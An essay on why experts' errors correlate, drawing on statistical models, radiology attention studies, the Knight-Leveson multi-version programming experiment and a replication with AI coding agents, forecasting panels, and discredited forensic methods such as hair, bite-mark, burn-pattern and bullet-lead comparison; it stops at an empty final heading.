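When two doctors misdiagnose the same patient, they may have learned the same wrong rule or relied on the same misleading test result, or one may have read the other's notes. These causes need different remedies, so a hospital that wants second opinions to catch more mistakes has to know which one caused the errors.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, distinguish two ways in which opinions become correlated. One person's opinion can influence another's, as when most of a group follows an opinion leader, or something else can influence both. For example, if sunny weather makes jurors more lenient, two jurors who never discuss the case will both lean towards acquittal when the sun is out. By a principle Dietrich and Spiekermann take from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, people who don't influence each other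 have independent opinions once we account for all such common causes.

Experts in one profession have several common causes of error, and they often influence one another as well.

| Cause | Example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The same evidence | Two radiologists read one blurred scan | A new scan or a different test |
| The same training in how to weigh evidence | Two doctors learned to dismiss a symptom that is sometimes serious | An expert from another school or specialty, or better training |
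| The same instruments or rules | Two pharmacists misread the same badly designed screen | A different display, or a check against the original prescription |
| The same human perception | Two people searching for one thing overlook another | A reader with a different task, or a method that doesn't depend on human attention |
| Communication or incentives to conform | A pathologist reads a senior colleague's diagnosis before looking at the slide | Separate judgments, and no penalty for disagreeing |

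A remedy for one cause of shared errors may do nothing about the others. For example, hiding the first radiologist's report from the second prevents copying, but both can still misread the same blurred scan.

Shared evidence can lead experts to the same mistake, but it is also the reason they agree when they are right. Dietrich and Spiekermann call the weather during a jury trial a non-evidential cause, since it has nothing to do with whether the defendant is guilty. A court could remove the weather's influence without making jurors less accurate, but jurors would become less accurate if they ignored fingerprints to be more independent of one another. It is usually better to add evidence, such as a second scan of a patient, than to take it away.

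### A model of shared evidence and shared training

Broomell and Budescu built a mathematical model of how evidence and training make experts' judgments similar. In the model, all the experts see the same cues, which are pieces of information such as the results of medical tests. Each expert's judgment is a weighted sum of the cues plus a random error:

judgment = (weight 1 × cue 1) + (weight 2 × cue 2) + … + random error

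The weights are never negative, and each expert's weights add up to 1. Training affects the weights by teaching experts which cues matter and how much.

Five parameters determine the correlation between two experts' judgments:

- **Cue correlation**, or how closely the cues move together, raises it.
- **Similarity of weights**, the correlation between the weights that the two experts use, raises it.
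- **Number of cues** raises it, according to Broomell and Budescu.
- **Unevenness of weights**, or how much more an expert relies on some cues than on others, lowers it.
- **Noise-to-signal ratio**, the variance of an expert's random error divided by the variance of the weighted sum, lowers it.

Extra cues can either lower or raise the correlation between experts' judgments. In Broomell and Budescu's formula, they lower it if the other four parameters stay the same and the experts' weights differ at all. They can raise it when they lead experts to spread their weights more evenly.

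If two experts have the same noise-to-signal ratio, the model simplifies to:

correlation between judgments = correlation between weighted sums / (1 + noise-to-signal ratio)

Suppose two doctors estimate how severe an illness is from a blood test and a scan. The two results have a correlation of 0.3, and each doctor's noise-to-signal ratio is 0.25. If one doctor uses only the blood test and the other only the scan, their judgments have a correlation of 0.3/1.25 = 0.24. If both doctors learned to weight the two results equally, their weighted sums are identical, so their judgments have a correlation of 1/1.25 = 0.80. The table also includes a pair of doctors with opposite preferences and a case where the two results are more closely correlated.

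| How the doctors weight the two results | Results correlated at 0.3 | Results correlated at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Each uses a different one | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Each gives two-thirds of the weight to a different one | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Both weight them equally | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Training that leads both doctors to use the same information can thus more than triple the correlation between their judgments. But doctors without similar training can also reach similar judgments. If the blood test and the scan usually agree, it matters much less which one a doctor prefers.

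Broomell and Budescu conclude that correlation among the cues experts use is usually the most important of the influences they compared. They simulated four groups of 1,000 experts, each group with its own method of weighting eight cues. The experts agreed on which four cues mattered most but not on their order. Differences in weighting had little effect on the correlation between their judgments. Real experts can also differ in this way. Broomell and Budescu cite earlier research in which pathologists weighted the features of biopsy slides very differently.

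They also tested the model on 16 self-described baseball experts, who estimated the value of unnamed players from four or five statistics. Judgments were most similar in the group whose statistics were most correlated (0.88) and least similar in the group whose statistics were least correlated (0.61). The model's predictions for the four groups were off by 0.02 to 0.08. The median noise-to-signal ratio was 0.26, so the 0.25 in the example is realistic for people who judge from a short list of numbers. But each group had only three to five people, so the test is weak evidence about professions such as medicine.

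The model gives the correlation between experts' judgments, which can differ from the correlation between their errors, and this matters when judging the effects of training. For the doctors who weight both results equally, when the results have a correlation of 0.3, the correlation between their judgments is 0.80 in both of the following cases. If the true severity is exactly the average of the two results, the doctors' only errors are random and the error correlation is 0. If the true severity depends on the blood test alone, both doctors err in the same direction whenever the scan result differs from the blood test result, and the error correlation is 0.68.

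Doctors who each use a different result may even make opposite errors. Suppose the true value is the average of a blood test and a scan. If the blood test is high compared with the scan, the doctor who uses the blood test will estimate too high and the doctor who uses the scan will estimate too low. Their errors then have a correlation of −0.58, although their judgments are positively correlated. Averaging their estimates cancels the errors that come from using only one result.

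Broomell and Budescu also assume that experts are unbiased, so their model leaves out any error that training adds to every estimate. The model treats misperception as random error, which makes experts' estimates less alike, but people sometimes miss the same thing.

### Mistakes that come from human attention

In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of lung scans for nodules (abnormal growths). The last set also contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists missed it, and eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it. The chance that two radiologists picked at random from the 24 both missed the gorilla is 69%.

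The researchers gave the same task to 25 people without medical training. This group was worse than the radiologists at finding nodules, and all 25 missed the gorilla, so radiology training can't fully explain the radiologists' mistake. People concentrating on one task often don't notice something unexpected, even in plain view, which psychologists call inattentional blindness.

The experiment doesn't settle whether training made the radiologists more or less likely to notice the gorilla. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024) point out in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review of 14 papers, that only four of the 49 participants saw it, too few for a clear comparison. They also describe a larger survey, in which 699 anaesthesiologists and trainees assessed a chest X-ray with a gorilla's head hidden in the shadow of the heart. Only 34 (4.9%) reported it, and experience made little difference.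 The survey may have undercounted those who noticed, because it relied on what participants wrote when asked for comments on the case.

Radiologists also miss abnormalities that matter to patients. In another study that Hults and colleagues review, 50 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules. The final scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three radiologists failed to report the mass, and 15 failed to report the lymph nodes. The mass lay outside the chest wall, where people looking for lung nodules had little reason to search.

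These radiologists shared the limits of human attention and an instruction about what to look for, and a hospital can change the instruction. One study used brain scans of 60 patients with known lesions. Neuroradiologists doing a routine reading missed lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists asked to look for that type of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 patients. Hults and colleagues therefore suggest an additional review by people with different expectations or goals. A second radiologist who is also looking only for lung nodules may be a poor safeguard against missing a breast tumour, even if the two radiologists have never met and trained in different countries.

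Experience does sometimes help people notice the unexpected. In a simulated traffic stop, 58% of police trainees failed to see a gun on the car's dashboard, compared with 33% of experienced officers. The officers may have been more prepared for a gun than radiologists are for a gorilla, because guns are relevant to police work. But a third of the experienced officers still missed it, so adding a second officer is far from a guarantee that someone will see the gun.

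### Training also removes mistakes

Training can improve experts' accuracy even if it leads them to make the same mistakes. The radiologists found more nodules than the untrained people did, and practice brings further improvement. *The Production of and Market for New Physicians' Skill* (Epstein, Nicholson and Asch, 2013) found that new obstetricians' patients had steadily fewer complications as the doctors gained experience. Even so, first-year performance explained most of the variation between doctors over time. These lasting differences may come partly from training and partly from aptitude.

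Training may remove individual errors more easily than shared ones. Forecasters who took a short probability course studied by Satopää and colleagues had less noise than untrained ones (0.70 vs. 0.91) but almost the same average bias (0.45 vs. 0.46). Their squared error was lower (0.19 vs. 0.21), but bias accounted for a larger part of it. Broomell and Budescu's model gives a similar result for judgments. If training reduces the doctors' noise-to-signal ratio from 0.25 to 0.10, the correlation between two doctors who weight the test results equally rises from 0.80 to 0.91, even though they have learned nothing false.

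Training can reduce the number of mistakes experts make while increasing the fraction they share. Suppose untrained doctors get a yes-or-no diagnosis wrong for 20% of patients, and their errors are independent. Training reduces the error rate to 5%, but it includes a bad rule that makes every trained doctor wrong about the same 3% of patients. Each doctor's other errors, which affect 2% of patients, are independent.

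| | Untrained doctors | Trained doctors |
|---|---|---|
| One doctor is wrong | 20% | 5% |
| A second doctor repeats the first one's mistake | 20% | 61% |
| Both doctors are wrong | 4% | 3% |
| Error correlation | 0 | 0.59 |

A patient who consults two doctors is better off with trained ones, even though their errors are much more strongly correlated. That would change if the bad rule affected 4.5% of patients instead of 3%, because two trained doctors would then both be wrong more often than two untrained ones, even though each trained doctor would still be wrong only 5% of the time.

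The advantage of training also shrinks as the number of doctors grows. A majority of nine untrained doctors would be wrong about 2% of patients, while a majority of trained doctors would be wrong about at least 3%, however many there were. This comparison overstates the accuracy of the untrained majority, because in practice untrained doctors' errors would also coincide on hard cases.

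## How correlated expert errors have turned out to be

Programming is an unusually clean test of whether people who work separately err independently, because researchers can run each person's program on a million inputs and check every answer. The answer mattered to engineers because N-version programming, the technique behind Eckhardt and Lee's theory, relies on separately written programs to outvote a faulty one. When Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, the Airbus A310 airliner already used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps. Swedish railways did the same for signals around Gothenburg, which turned red if the two programs disagreed.

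### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Knight and Leveson asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, to write a program for a simple missile-defence system. The program had to check simulated radar points against 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size, and then decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project with one another. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They used different tests for each program because a common set might have filtered out shared mistakes.

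The researchers then ran all the accepted programs on the same million random inputs, which they thought equivalent to about twenty years of use. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program that had been through several million tests. The students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 inputs, or 0.07%.

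Even independent programs will sometimes fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson worked out how often this should happen from each program's own failure rate:

chance of a joint failure = 1 − chance that no program fails − chance that exactly one fails

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post on the experiment, puts the expected number of joint failures at about 127 if the programs failed independently. Two or more programs failed on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many. On two of those inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed. The 1,255 joint failures were about 100 standard deviations above the expected number, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence.

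The students shared mistakes even across universities. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all 323.

The published counts also show how much protection using more than one program still gave. When one program failed on an input, another program chosen at random also failed on it 1.8% of the time, compared with 0.05% if failures had been independent. The table shows the results of voting among three programs, averaged over every possible group of three.

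| | Failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| One program | 702 |
| Majority of three programs | 37 |
| Majority of three, if failures were independent | 1 |

Voting made failures 19 times rarer, but it would have made them more than 600 times rarer if the programs' errors had been independent. The error correlation, averaged over all pairs of programs, was only about 0.018. When errors are this rare, independent programs almost never fail together, so even a tiny correlation multiplies the number of joint failures.

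### Why the programs failed together

Some students made the same reasoning mistake when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check this by measuring the angle the points form at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but these students forgot about 180. One program failed on 231 inputs for this reason, and another failed on 37 of the same inputs. Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in total, about half of which involved two or more programs.

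A shared misconception doesn't always make programs fail together. Four students mistakenly compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different answers when a computer rounds numbers. This mistake made each of the four programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made two or more fail on the same input only eight times.

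Different mistakes can also cause joint failures. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced the failures to particular faults and found that some apparently unrelated errors made programs fail on the same inputs. They concluded that certain special cases cause difficulty in several parts of the problem. *Software reliability experiments data analysis and investigation*, an analysis of 20 programs from another experiment, also found that both related and unrelated errors caused joint failures. Eckhardt and Lee's theory of hard inputs predicts this pattern.

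The experiment can't show how much of the difficulty came from the students' education. They had all taken courses in mathematics and computer science, and they gave "surprisingly similar" answers when the researchers asked which parts of the problem had been hardest. Knight and Leveson suggested another possible explanation, that testing catches one person's slips more easily than widespread misconceptions. If so, careful testing would leave programs with fewer faults, but a larger fraction of those faults would be shared.

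### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that Knight and Leveson had used too small a problem, tested the programs inadequately and measured only "their casual programming process". In a UCLA experiment with six programs, Avizienis and Michael Lyu reported only one identical pair among the 82 faults that testers removed before accepting the programs.

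In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that a test of independence must check whether programs fail on the same inputs. Counting identical faults isn't enough, because different faults can also cause programs to fail on the same inputs. They found no sign that the UCLA group had run the necessary statistical test. They also noted that the UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the six programs less room to differ. A NASA group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, later analysed 20 programs written by a method close to UCLA's and also rejected independence.

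The reply is convincing on independence, but some limits of the original experiment remain. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that their result might not extend to other problems. Most of the students had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees, and professionals might share more mistakes or fewer. The most experienced participant, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program with several faults that also appeared in other students' programs.

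### The same experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI coding agents, which are language models that can write, run and correct programs. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the acceptance test. Of these 48, 27 had no failures on a million test inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if the programs failed independently.

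The most common fault was using the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. When the points form a long, flat triangle, the first circle is much larger. Changing the programming language often made no difference. Among 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting helped the AI programs less than it helped the students' programs. A majority vote of three programs failed on 131 inputs on average, about a third as many as a single program (387). One very faulty program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures. Without it, the benefit of voting would look even smaller.

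Ron and colleagues traced a few of the failures to the specification's ambiguous description of angles. Knight and Leveson thought none of their students' shared faults came from the specification. Shape of Code notes that people often suspect that a shared specification causes shared mistakes, but its author knows of no published study that tests this.

### Forecasts and numerical estimates

Broomell and Budescu compiled much higher correlations from earlier research: 0.60 for the managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine, 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. They infer that consulting many experts is often not worthwhile. But their list combines different kinds of correlation, and only the economic figures are clearly correlations between errors.

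Those figures come from *Combining Economic Forecasts* (Clemen and Winkler, 1986), which studied four leading computer models of the American economy. Clemen and Winkler compared the models' forecasts of growth in gross national product (GNP) with the actual outcome for each quarter from 1971 to 1982. They calculated the correlation between the errors of every pair of models, for growth with and without inflation, at four forecast horizons. All 48 correlations were between 0.82 and 0.96.

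Averaging the four forecasts therefore reduced error only slightly. For inflation-adjusted growth one quarter ahead, the models' mean squared errors averaged 12.7, while that of their combined forecast was 11.25, about 11% lower. If the four models had been equally accurate and their errors independent, it would have been about 75% lower.

Clemen and Winkler also tried using the correlations to weight the models, but this usually worked worse than a simple average. When errors are so highly correlated, small mistakes in estimating the correlations can produce absurd weights. In one extreme case, the four forecasts of growth ranged from 3.3% to 8.5% and the true figure was 6.8%, but the weighted combination was −9.0%.

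The correlations of 0.82 to 0.96 overstate how far the models shared avoidable mistakes, because they partly reflect changes in GNP that nobody could have foreseen. The figures also describe models maintained by four organisations, so they don't measure how often individual economists make the same misjudgment.

For the medical figures, Broomell and Budescu cite Winkler and Poses's *Evaluating and Combining Physicians' Probabilities of Survival in an Intensive Care Unit* (1993), which compared survival estimates from four types of doctor. A related study, *Are two (inexperienced) heads better than one (experienced) head?*, gathered separate estimates for 269 admissions from junior doctors, specialists in training and senior specialists. Broomell and Budescu describe the 0.76 to 0.79 as correlations between experts, but don't say whether they correlated judgments or errors.

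Either kind of correlation would exaggerate the doctors' shared mistakes. Correlations between judgments partly reflect real differences between patients, and correlations between errors partly reflect chance in which patients survive. The sports figures, from a 1971 study by Winkler, could also be either kind, but the *Time* figure is a correlation between judgments.

### Panels of technical experts

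A better source of evidence is Delft University of Technology's collection of studies in which experts answered questions about their own fields, including some whose answers the researchers knew. In *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, Kallen and Cooke (2002) recorded whether each expert's middle estimate on these test questions was above or below the truth, then tested whether the experts in each panel overestimated and underestimated independently of one another.

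Kallen and Cooke rejected independence in 12 of the 26 panels they tested, and remarked that many people would have expected stronger signs of dependence. But some panels answered only seven or eight test questions, which is too few to reveal anything except a very strong correlation. They rejected independence in ten of the 11 panels with at least 19 questions, but in only two of the 15 with fewer. So the panels where they did not reject independence are weak evidence that experts on those panels erred independently.

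In one of the panels, eight experts on how material disperses in the atmosphere answered 23 test questions for a nuclear safety study. On 10 of the questions, all eight overestimated or all eight underestimated. If their errors had been independent, this would be expected on less than one question, given how often each expert underestimated. The average correlation between the directions of their errors was 0.55. It was 0.32 for a panel of five investment managers who estimated office rents in Dutch cities, though the statistical test didn't reject independence for that panel.

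These figures are based only on the direction of each error, and the correlations may be higher when size is included. If the errors were normally distributed around zero, a correlation of 0.55 between their directions would correspond to about 0.76 between the errors themselves.

*An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts* (Wilson, 2017) later analysed every study in the Delft database. Correlations between experts were more common than correlations within one expert's judgments. In studies where experts' judgments were correlated with one another's, methods that allowed for this gave better forecasts. So accounting for dependence can help, even though it failed with the four economic models.

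### The claim that crowds have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro cited a 2014 article by Albert Mannes and colleagues for his range of correlations among human forecasters, 0.1 to 0.3, but gave no page or table. An earlier draft of that research, *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012), reports how much averaging improves accuracy, and its results suggest higher correlations.

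Across 40 sets of laboratory estimates of quantities such as temperatures, distances and prices, the crowd's average had an error 37% smaller than a typical individual's. For professional economists who forecast six indicators between 1969 and 2009, the error was only 21% smaller. These figures give a rough estimate of ρ, the correlation between two people's errors, if errors follow a normal distribution and everyone is equally accurate. Averaging a large crowd then multiplies the typical error by the square root of ρ, so the correlation is about 0.63² = 0.40 for the laboratory estimates and 0.79² = 0.62 for the economists.

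Both estimates include any bias the whole crowd shares, and the economists' figure also includes unpredictable events, so neither measures ρ precisely. They are still a reason not to rely on the range of 0.1 to 0.3 unless someone traces it to particular data. Spiro's comparison of people with AI models depends heavily on that range. Five forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, while at 0.62 they are equivalent to about 1.4.

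### The results together

The last column of the table applies the effective-number formula to five experts, wherever the correlation is known to be between errors.

| Field | Task | Measure | Value | Effective number out of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Write a missile-launch program | Error correlation, average over pairs | 0.018 | 4.7 |
| Property | Estimate office rents | Correlation between directions of error | 0.32 | 2.2 |
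| Nuclear safety | Estimate atmospheric dispersion | Correlation between directions of error | 0.55 | 1.6 |
| Economics | Forecast six indicators | Error correlation inferred from averaging | About 0.62 | 1.4 |
| Economics | Forecast GNP growth with computer models | Error correlation | 0.82–0.96 | 1.0–1.2 |
| Publishing | Forecast magazine pages sold | Correlation between judgments | 0.60 | Unknown |
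| Medicine | Estimate survival in intensive care | Judgments or errors, unspecified | 0.76–0.79 | Unknown |
| Sport | Forecast results | Judgments or errors, unspecified | 0.84–0.97 | Unknown |

Economic forecasters work from much the same public data, and none of them can avoid the errors that come from unforeseeable events. A careful programmer can in principle avoid every mistake, because the specification determines the right answer, and a program's failures depend on the details of its code. Because the tasks differ in these ways, differences in how correlated the errors are don't show that programmers think far more independently than economists.

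Correlations also tend to be low when experts fail at very different rates. The Irvine counterpart of the Virginia program that failed on 323 inputs failed on all of them too, so it offered no protection against those failures. Yet the two programs' error correlation is only 0.59, because the Irvine program also failed on 613 inputs that the Virginia program got right.

There is little evidence here from the professions in which people most often assume that experts err independently. The noise audits of underwriters and judges didn't measure errors, and a criminal sentence has no agreed correct answer to measure error against. Professional programmers may differ from students. To measure errors in doctors' survival estimates, researchers would need to separate mistaken estimates from chance outcomes, for instance by comparing each doctor's estimates with survival rates in large groups of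 similar patients.

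## Forensic disciplines built on a shared invalid method

Crime laboratories often ask a second examiner to confirm a match before reporting it to a court. In some disciplines, this check was close to useless. For decades, American examiners compared hairs, bite marks, burn patterns and the lead in bullets using methods that nobody had properly tested on cases with known answers. The methods turned out to be unsound, but everyone in the discipline had learned to overlook their flaws, so a second examiner with the same training was unlikely to notice them.

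### Reliability and validity

Scientists call a method reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if the result is true. American courts blur the distinction because the federal rule on expert evidence uses "reliable" for something closer to "valid". A second examiner who repeats a comparison mainly tests reliability in the scientific sense.

Suppose a laboratory compares hairs from crime scenes with the hair of 1,000 innocent suspects, and its rule is to report a match whenever two hairs look alike. By coincidence, 100 of the suspects have hair that looks like the crime-scene hair it is compared with. Each examiner applies the rule correctly 98% of the time, and examiners' mistakes in applying it are independent.

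| Cause of the false match | Reported by one examiner | Confirmed by a second |
|---|---|---|
| The rule itself | 98 | 96 |
| An examiner's slip | 18 | Fewer than 1 |
| Total | 116 | 96 |

The two examiners agree on 96% of the hairs. The second catches nearly all of the first one's slips but confirms almost every false match that comes from following the rule.

The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Forensic Feature Comparison Evidence* (2025), part of a manual for American judges, says that having a second examiner repeat comparisons without knowing the first result would presumably test repeatability more than accuracy, though some people argue that laboratories can show a method is valid this way. To measure accuracy, researchers have to give examiners samples whose source is already known.

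Two official reviews found few such tests. In 2009, a National Academy of Sciences committee concluded that no forensic method except DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to consistently connect evidence to one particular person. In 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) said that methods relying on an examiner's judgment need studies that measure how often examiners are wrong.

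The National District Attorneys Association objected, suggesting, according to the National Academies, that methods based on experience rather than science don't require validation studies. PCAST replied that it wasn't clear how else anyone could test them. PCAST has the better argument, because people learn from their mistakes only if they find out about them. An examiner whose false match helps to convict someone may never find out, since the conviction seems to confirm the match.

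### Hair comparison

Before DNA testing of hair became routine at the FBI around 2000, its examiners used a microscope to compare hair from a crime scene with a suspect's hair side by side, looking at features such as colour and pigment. This can rule some people out, but an examiner can't tell how strongly a match points to a suspect without knowing how many other people have similar hair, and nobody knew that. As the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) recounts in *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis Review Project*, the 2009 committee found no accepted statistics on how common particular features were and no uniform standard for how many features had to agree.

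Between 2009 and 2012, DNA tests cleared three men whom juries had convicted partly on the testimony of three different FBI examiners. In the case of one, Santae Tribble, a hair from the crime scene turned out to be a dog's, and his lawyer pointed out that two FBI-trained analysts had mistaken it for human hair.

The FBI and the Justice Department then agreed to review old cases with NACDL and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people. They announced the first results in the Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015). Examiners' testimony had helped the prosecution in 268 of the trials reviewed, and it included erroneous statements in 257 of those (96%). Twenty-six of the 28 examiners had made such statements in court or in laboratory reports. The reviewers found errors in 33 of the 35 trials known to have ended in a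 death sentence, and nine of the condemned defendants had already been executed.

"Erroneous" has a specific meaning here. The four organisations agreed on what hair comparison could support, and counted any statement that went further as an error. There were three types:

- saying that a hair came from one person and nobody else;
- giving a probability or other statistical weight to the match;
- citing the number of hairs or cases the examiner had worked on, to make the match seem more certain.

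An examiner who exaggerated the importance of a correct match therefore counts towards the 257, but one who reported a false match in cautious language does not. The 96% measures overstated testimony, and the rate of false matches was probably much lower. In 2002, Max Houck and Bruce Budowle published DNA results for 80 hairs that FBI examiners had associated with particular people. Nine of the hairs (11%) came from someone else.

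The overstatements also show why error correlation can be a poor guide to how much a second expert helps. If two examiners each overstate their evidence in 96% of trials and their errors are independent, both will do so in 92% of trials (0.96 × 0.96). The correlation is zero, but the second examiner avoids only 4% of the first one's mistakes because the error is mostly bias, in the terms used for the appraisers.

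Over 25 years, the FBI also taught several hundred state and local examiners in two-week courses that included some of the same flawed language its own examiners used in court. Norman Reimer, then NACDL's executive director, reasoned that countless state examiners had almost certainly made similar errors. This is plausible, but the review covered only the FBI's examiners, so it doesn't show how often their students repeated the exaggerations.

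### Bite marks

Forensic dentists compare injuries on a victim's skin with a suspect's teeth. In *Bitemark Analysis*, Sauerwein, Butler and colleagues (2023) reviewed the research on this method for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They found that the evidence didn't support three of its premises: that everyone's front teeth form a unique pattern, that skin records this pattern accurately, and that examiners can interpret the mark well enough to tell whose teeth could have made it.

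Bite marks distort because skin is elastic, victims move, and injuries change as they swell and heal. According to NIST's summary of the draft review, no one has surveyed a population to find out how common particular features of the biting edges are. So even if skin took a perfect impression, a dentist couldn't say how many other people's teeth would fit it. Hair examiners likewise couldn't say how many other people's hair would match a sample.

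Bite-mark examiners also disagree with one another. NIST describes a 2016 study by Adam Freeman and Iain Pretty in which examiners often differed over whether an injury was a bite at all. Freeman and Pretty showed 39 certified examiners material from 100 cases. The first question was only whether there was enough evidence to give an opinion on whether the injury was a human bite. The examiners were unanimous on four cases. Unanimity is a strict standard for a group this large, because if each examiner independently had a 95% chance of giving the usual answer, all 39 would agree on only 14% of cases. But even a 90% majority occurred in only about 20 of the 100 cases.

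These examiners shared the assumption that a bite leaves a readable pattern, but they read the patterns differently. Their disagreement does not necessarily protect defendants, even though a second dentist may well reject the first one's match, because each side in a trial chooses its own witnesses. If each dentist had a 30% chance of seeing a match and their judgments were independent, a prosecutor who consulted ten dentists would have a 97% chance of finding at least one who saw it.

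In bite-mark cases, two dentists sometimes agreed and were both wrong. In 1985, two dentists told a Wisconsin jury that Robert Lee Stinson's teeth matched the bite marks on a murdered woman. Stinson spent 23 years in prison before DNA evidence and a new examination of the bite marks led to his release.

Forensic dentists learn their methods from shared standards as well as training. The American Board of Forensic Odontology certifies them and issues guidelines, which no longer let them say that a particular person made a bite mark. A dentist may only exclude a person, not exclude them, or call the result inconclusive.

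Three organisations of forensic dentists published a reply to NIST through the American Academy of Forensic Sciences (AAFS), *Forensic Odontology Response to the NIST Report and CIFS Video*. They accept that DNA has proved some past opinions wrong, but object that critics still judge them by the standards of the 1980s and 1990s, which they have abandoned. They also make several specific points:

- Teeth don't have to be unique to be informative. Height and eye color aren't unique either, but they still narrow down who someone might be.
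- Some parts of the body may distort a bite less than others, and NIST didn't consider whether examiners could use marks from those areas.
- The studies in which examiners disagreed may reflect unclear criteria or poor training. The dentists add that the 2016 study was unpublished and had no peer review.
- Excluding a suspect can prevent a wrongful conviction. They note that forensic dentists helped, without pay, to overturn Stinson's.

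The first point is correct in principle, but a feature that isn't unique is useful only if someone knows how common it is. The dentists agree that this needs more research. Exclusion is less safe than they suggest. NIST reported that bites by the same person on the same victim can look different, so a mismatch could wrongly clear the biter. The dentists also explain that good tests are scarce because researchers struggle to get ethical approval to create real bites from a known source.

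The dentists wanted NIST to encourage standards that would make examiners more consistent in recognising bites. *Is "Bitemark Analysis" Better than "Bitemark Comparisons"?* (2023) reports that a standards organisation NIST supports instead stated that its dental subcommittee does not develop standards for recognising or comparing bitemarks. Standards could reduce the noise in examiners' judgments, but they could also lead more examiners to make the same mistake if the premises are unsound.

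### Burn patterns

Fire investigators use the marks a fire leaves to work out where it started and whether someone set it. Many learned from older colleagues and handbooks that the deepest burns show where a fire began, and that irregular burns on a floor show where someone poured a flammable liquid. These rules can fail after flashover, when hot gases near the ceiling ignite almost everything in a room. The fire then burns most fiercely where it gets air, such as near an open door, which may be far from where it started.

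Prosecutors in Jacksonville, Florida, charged Gerald Lewis with murder over a house fire that killed six people, partly because burns on the floor suggested a flammable liquid. In 1991, John Lentini and John DeHaan, two experts working for the prosecution, furnished a similar house nearby and set fire to it without flammable liquid. The living room reached flashover in less than five minutes, and the fire left the kind of burns that investigators had wrongly treated as a sign of arson. Prosecutors then dropped the charges.

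The National Fire Protection Association published a guide in 1992 that rejected several of the old rules, but many investigators continued to misread burn patterns. In 2005, investigators from the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives set fire to two test rooms in Las Vegas and let each burn for about two minutes after flashover. They asked 53 people at a training seminar for fire investigators which quarter of each room the fire had started in. Only three were right about the first room, and three about the second, according to a 2008 paper by Steven Carman.

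If the investigators had guessed at random, about 13 would have been right, and the chance of three or fewer being right would have been roughly one in 4,000. Many of them must have followed misleading signs, because difficulty reading the burns would not alone explain so poor a result. For the first room, the chance that two investigators picked at random were both wrong is 89%.

The exercise is unusually direct evidence of shared error, because the organisers knew where the fires had started and all 53 people judged the same two rooms. It doesn't give the error rate of real investigations, which can also use witnesses, laboratory tests and a careful search of the debris. Some real fires also never reach flashover, and investigators can be more accurate when firefighters put a fire out soon after flashover.

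### Bullet lead

The FBI's comparison of bullet lead failed even though its measurements were good. When a bullet was too damaged to link to a gun, or the police had no gun, FBI examiners measured small amounts of elements such as antimony and arsenic in the lead. They compared the results with those for bullets found in a suspect's possession. If the lead was indistinguishable, examiners might testify that the bullets came from the same batch of molten lead, or even from the same box.

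Comparative bullet-lead analysis relied on the assumption that each batch of lead had its own composition, so that a match pointed to a small group of bullets. In 2002, Erik Randich, the retired FBI metallurgist William Tobin and their colleagues used records from lead refiners to challenge this assumption. The FBI then asked the National Research Council to review the method.

In *Forensic Analysis: Weighing Bullet Lead Evidence* (2004), a National Research Council committee found the chemical measurements sound but the conclusions drawn from them too strong. One batch of lead could produce 12,000 to 35 million small-calibre bullets, enough to fill 240 to 700,000 boxes of 50. Different batches could have compositions too similar to tell apart, and one box could contain bullets from several batches. Nobody had the data to say how likely a bullet from an unconnected person was to match.

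Repeating the measurement would not have exposed any of these problems, because a second instrument would have given nearly the same numbers. A second laboratory was also unlikely to object, because the FBI did almost all bullet-lead comparisons in the United States. With one laboratory using one method, the field was a monoculture even by a strict definition. The FBI stopped using the method in 2005.

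### Two bite-mark convictions in 2026

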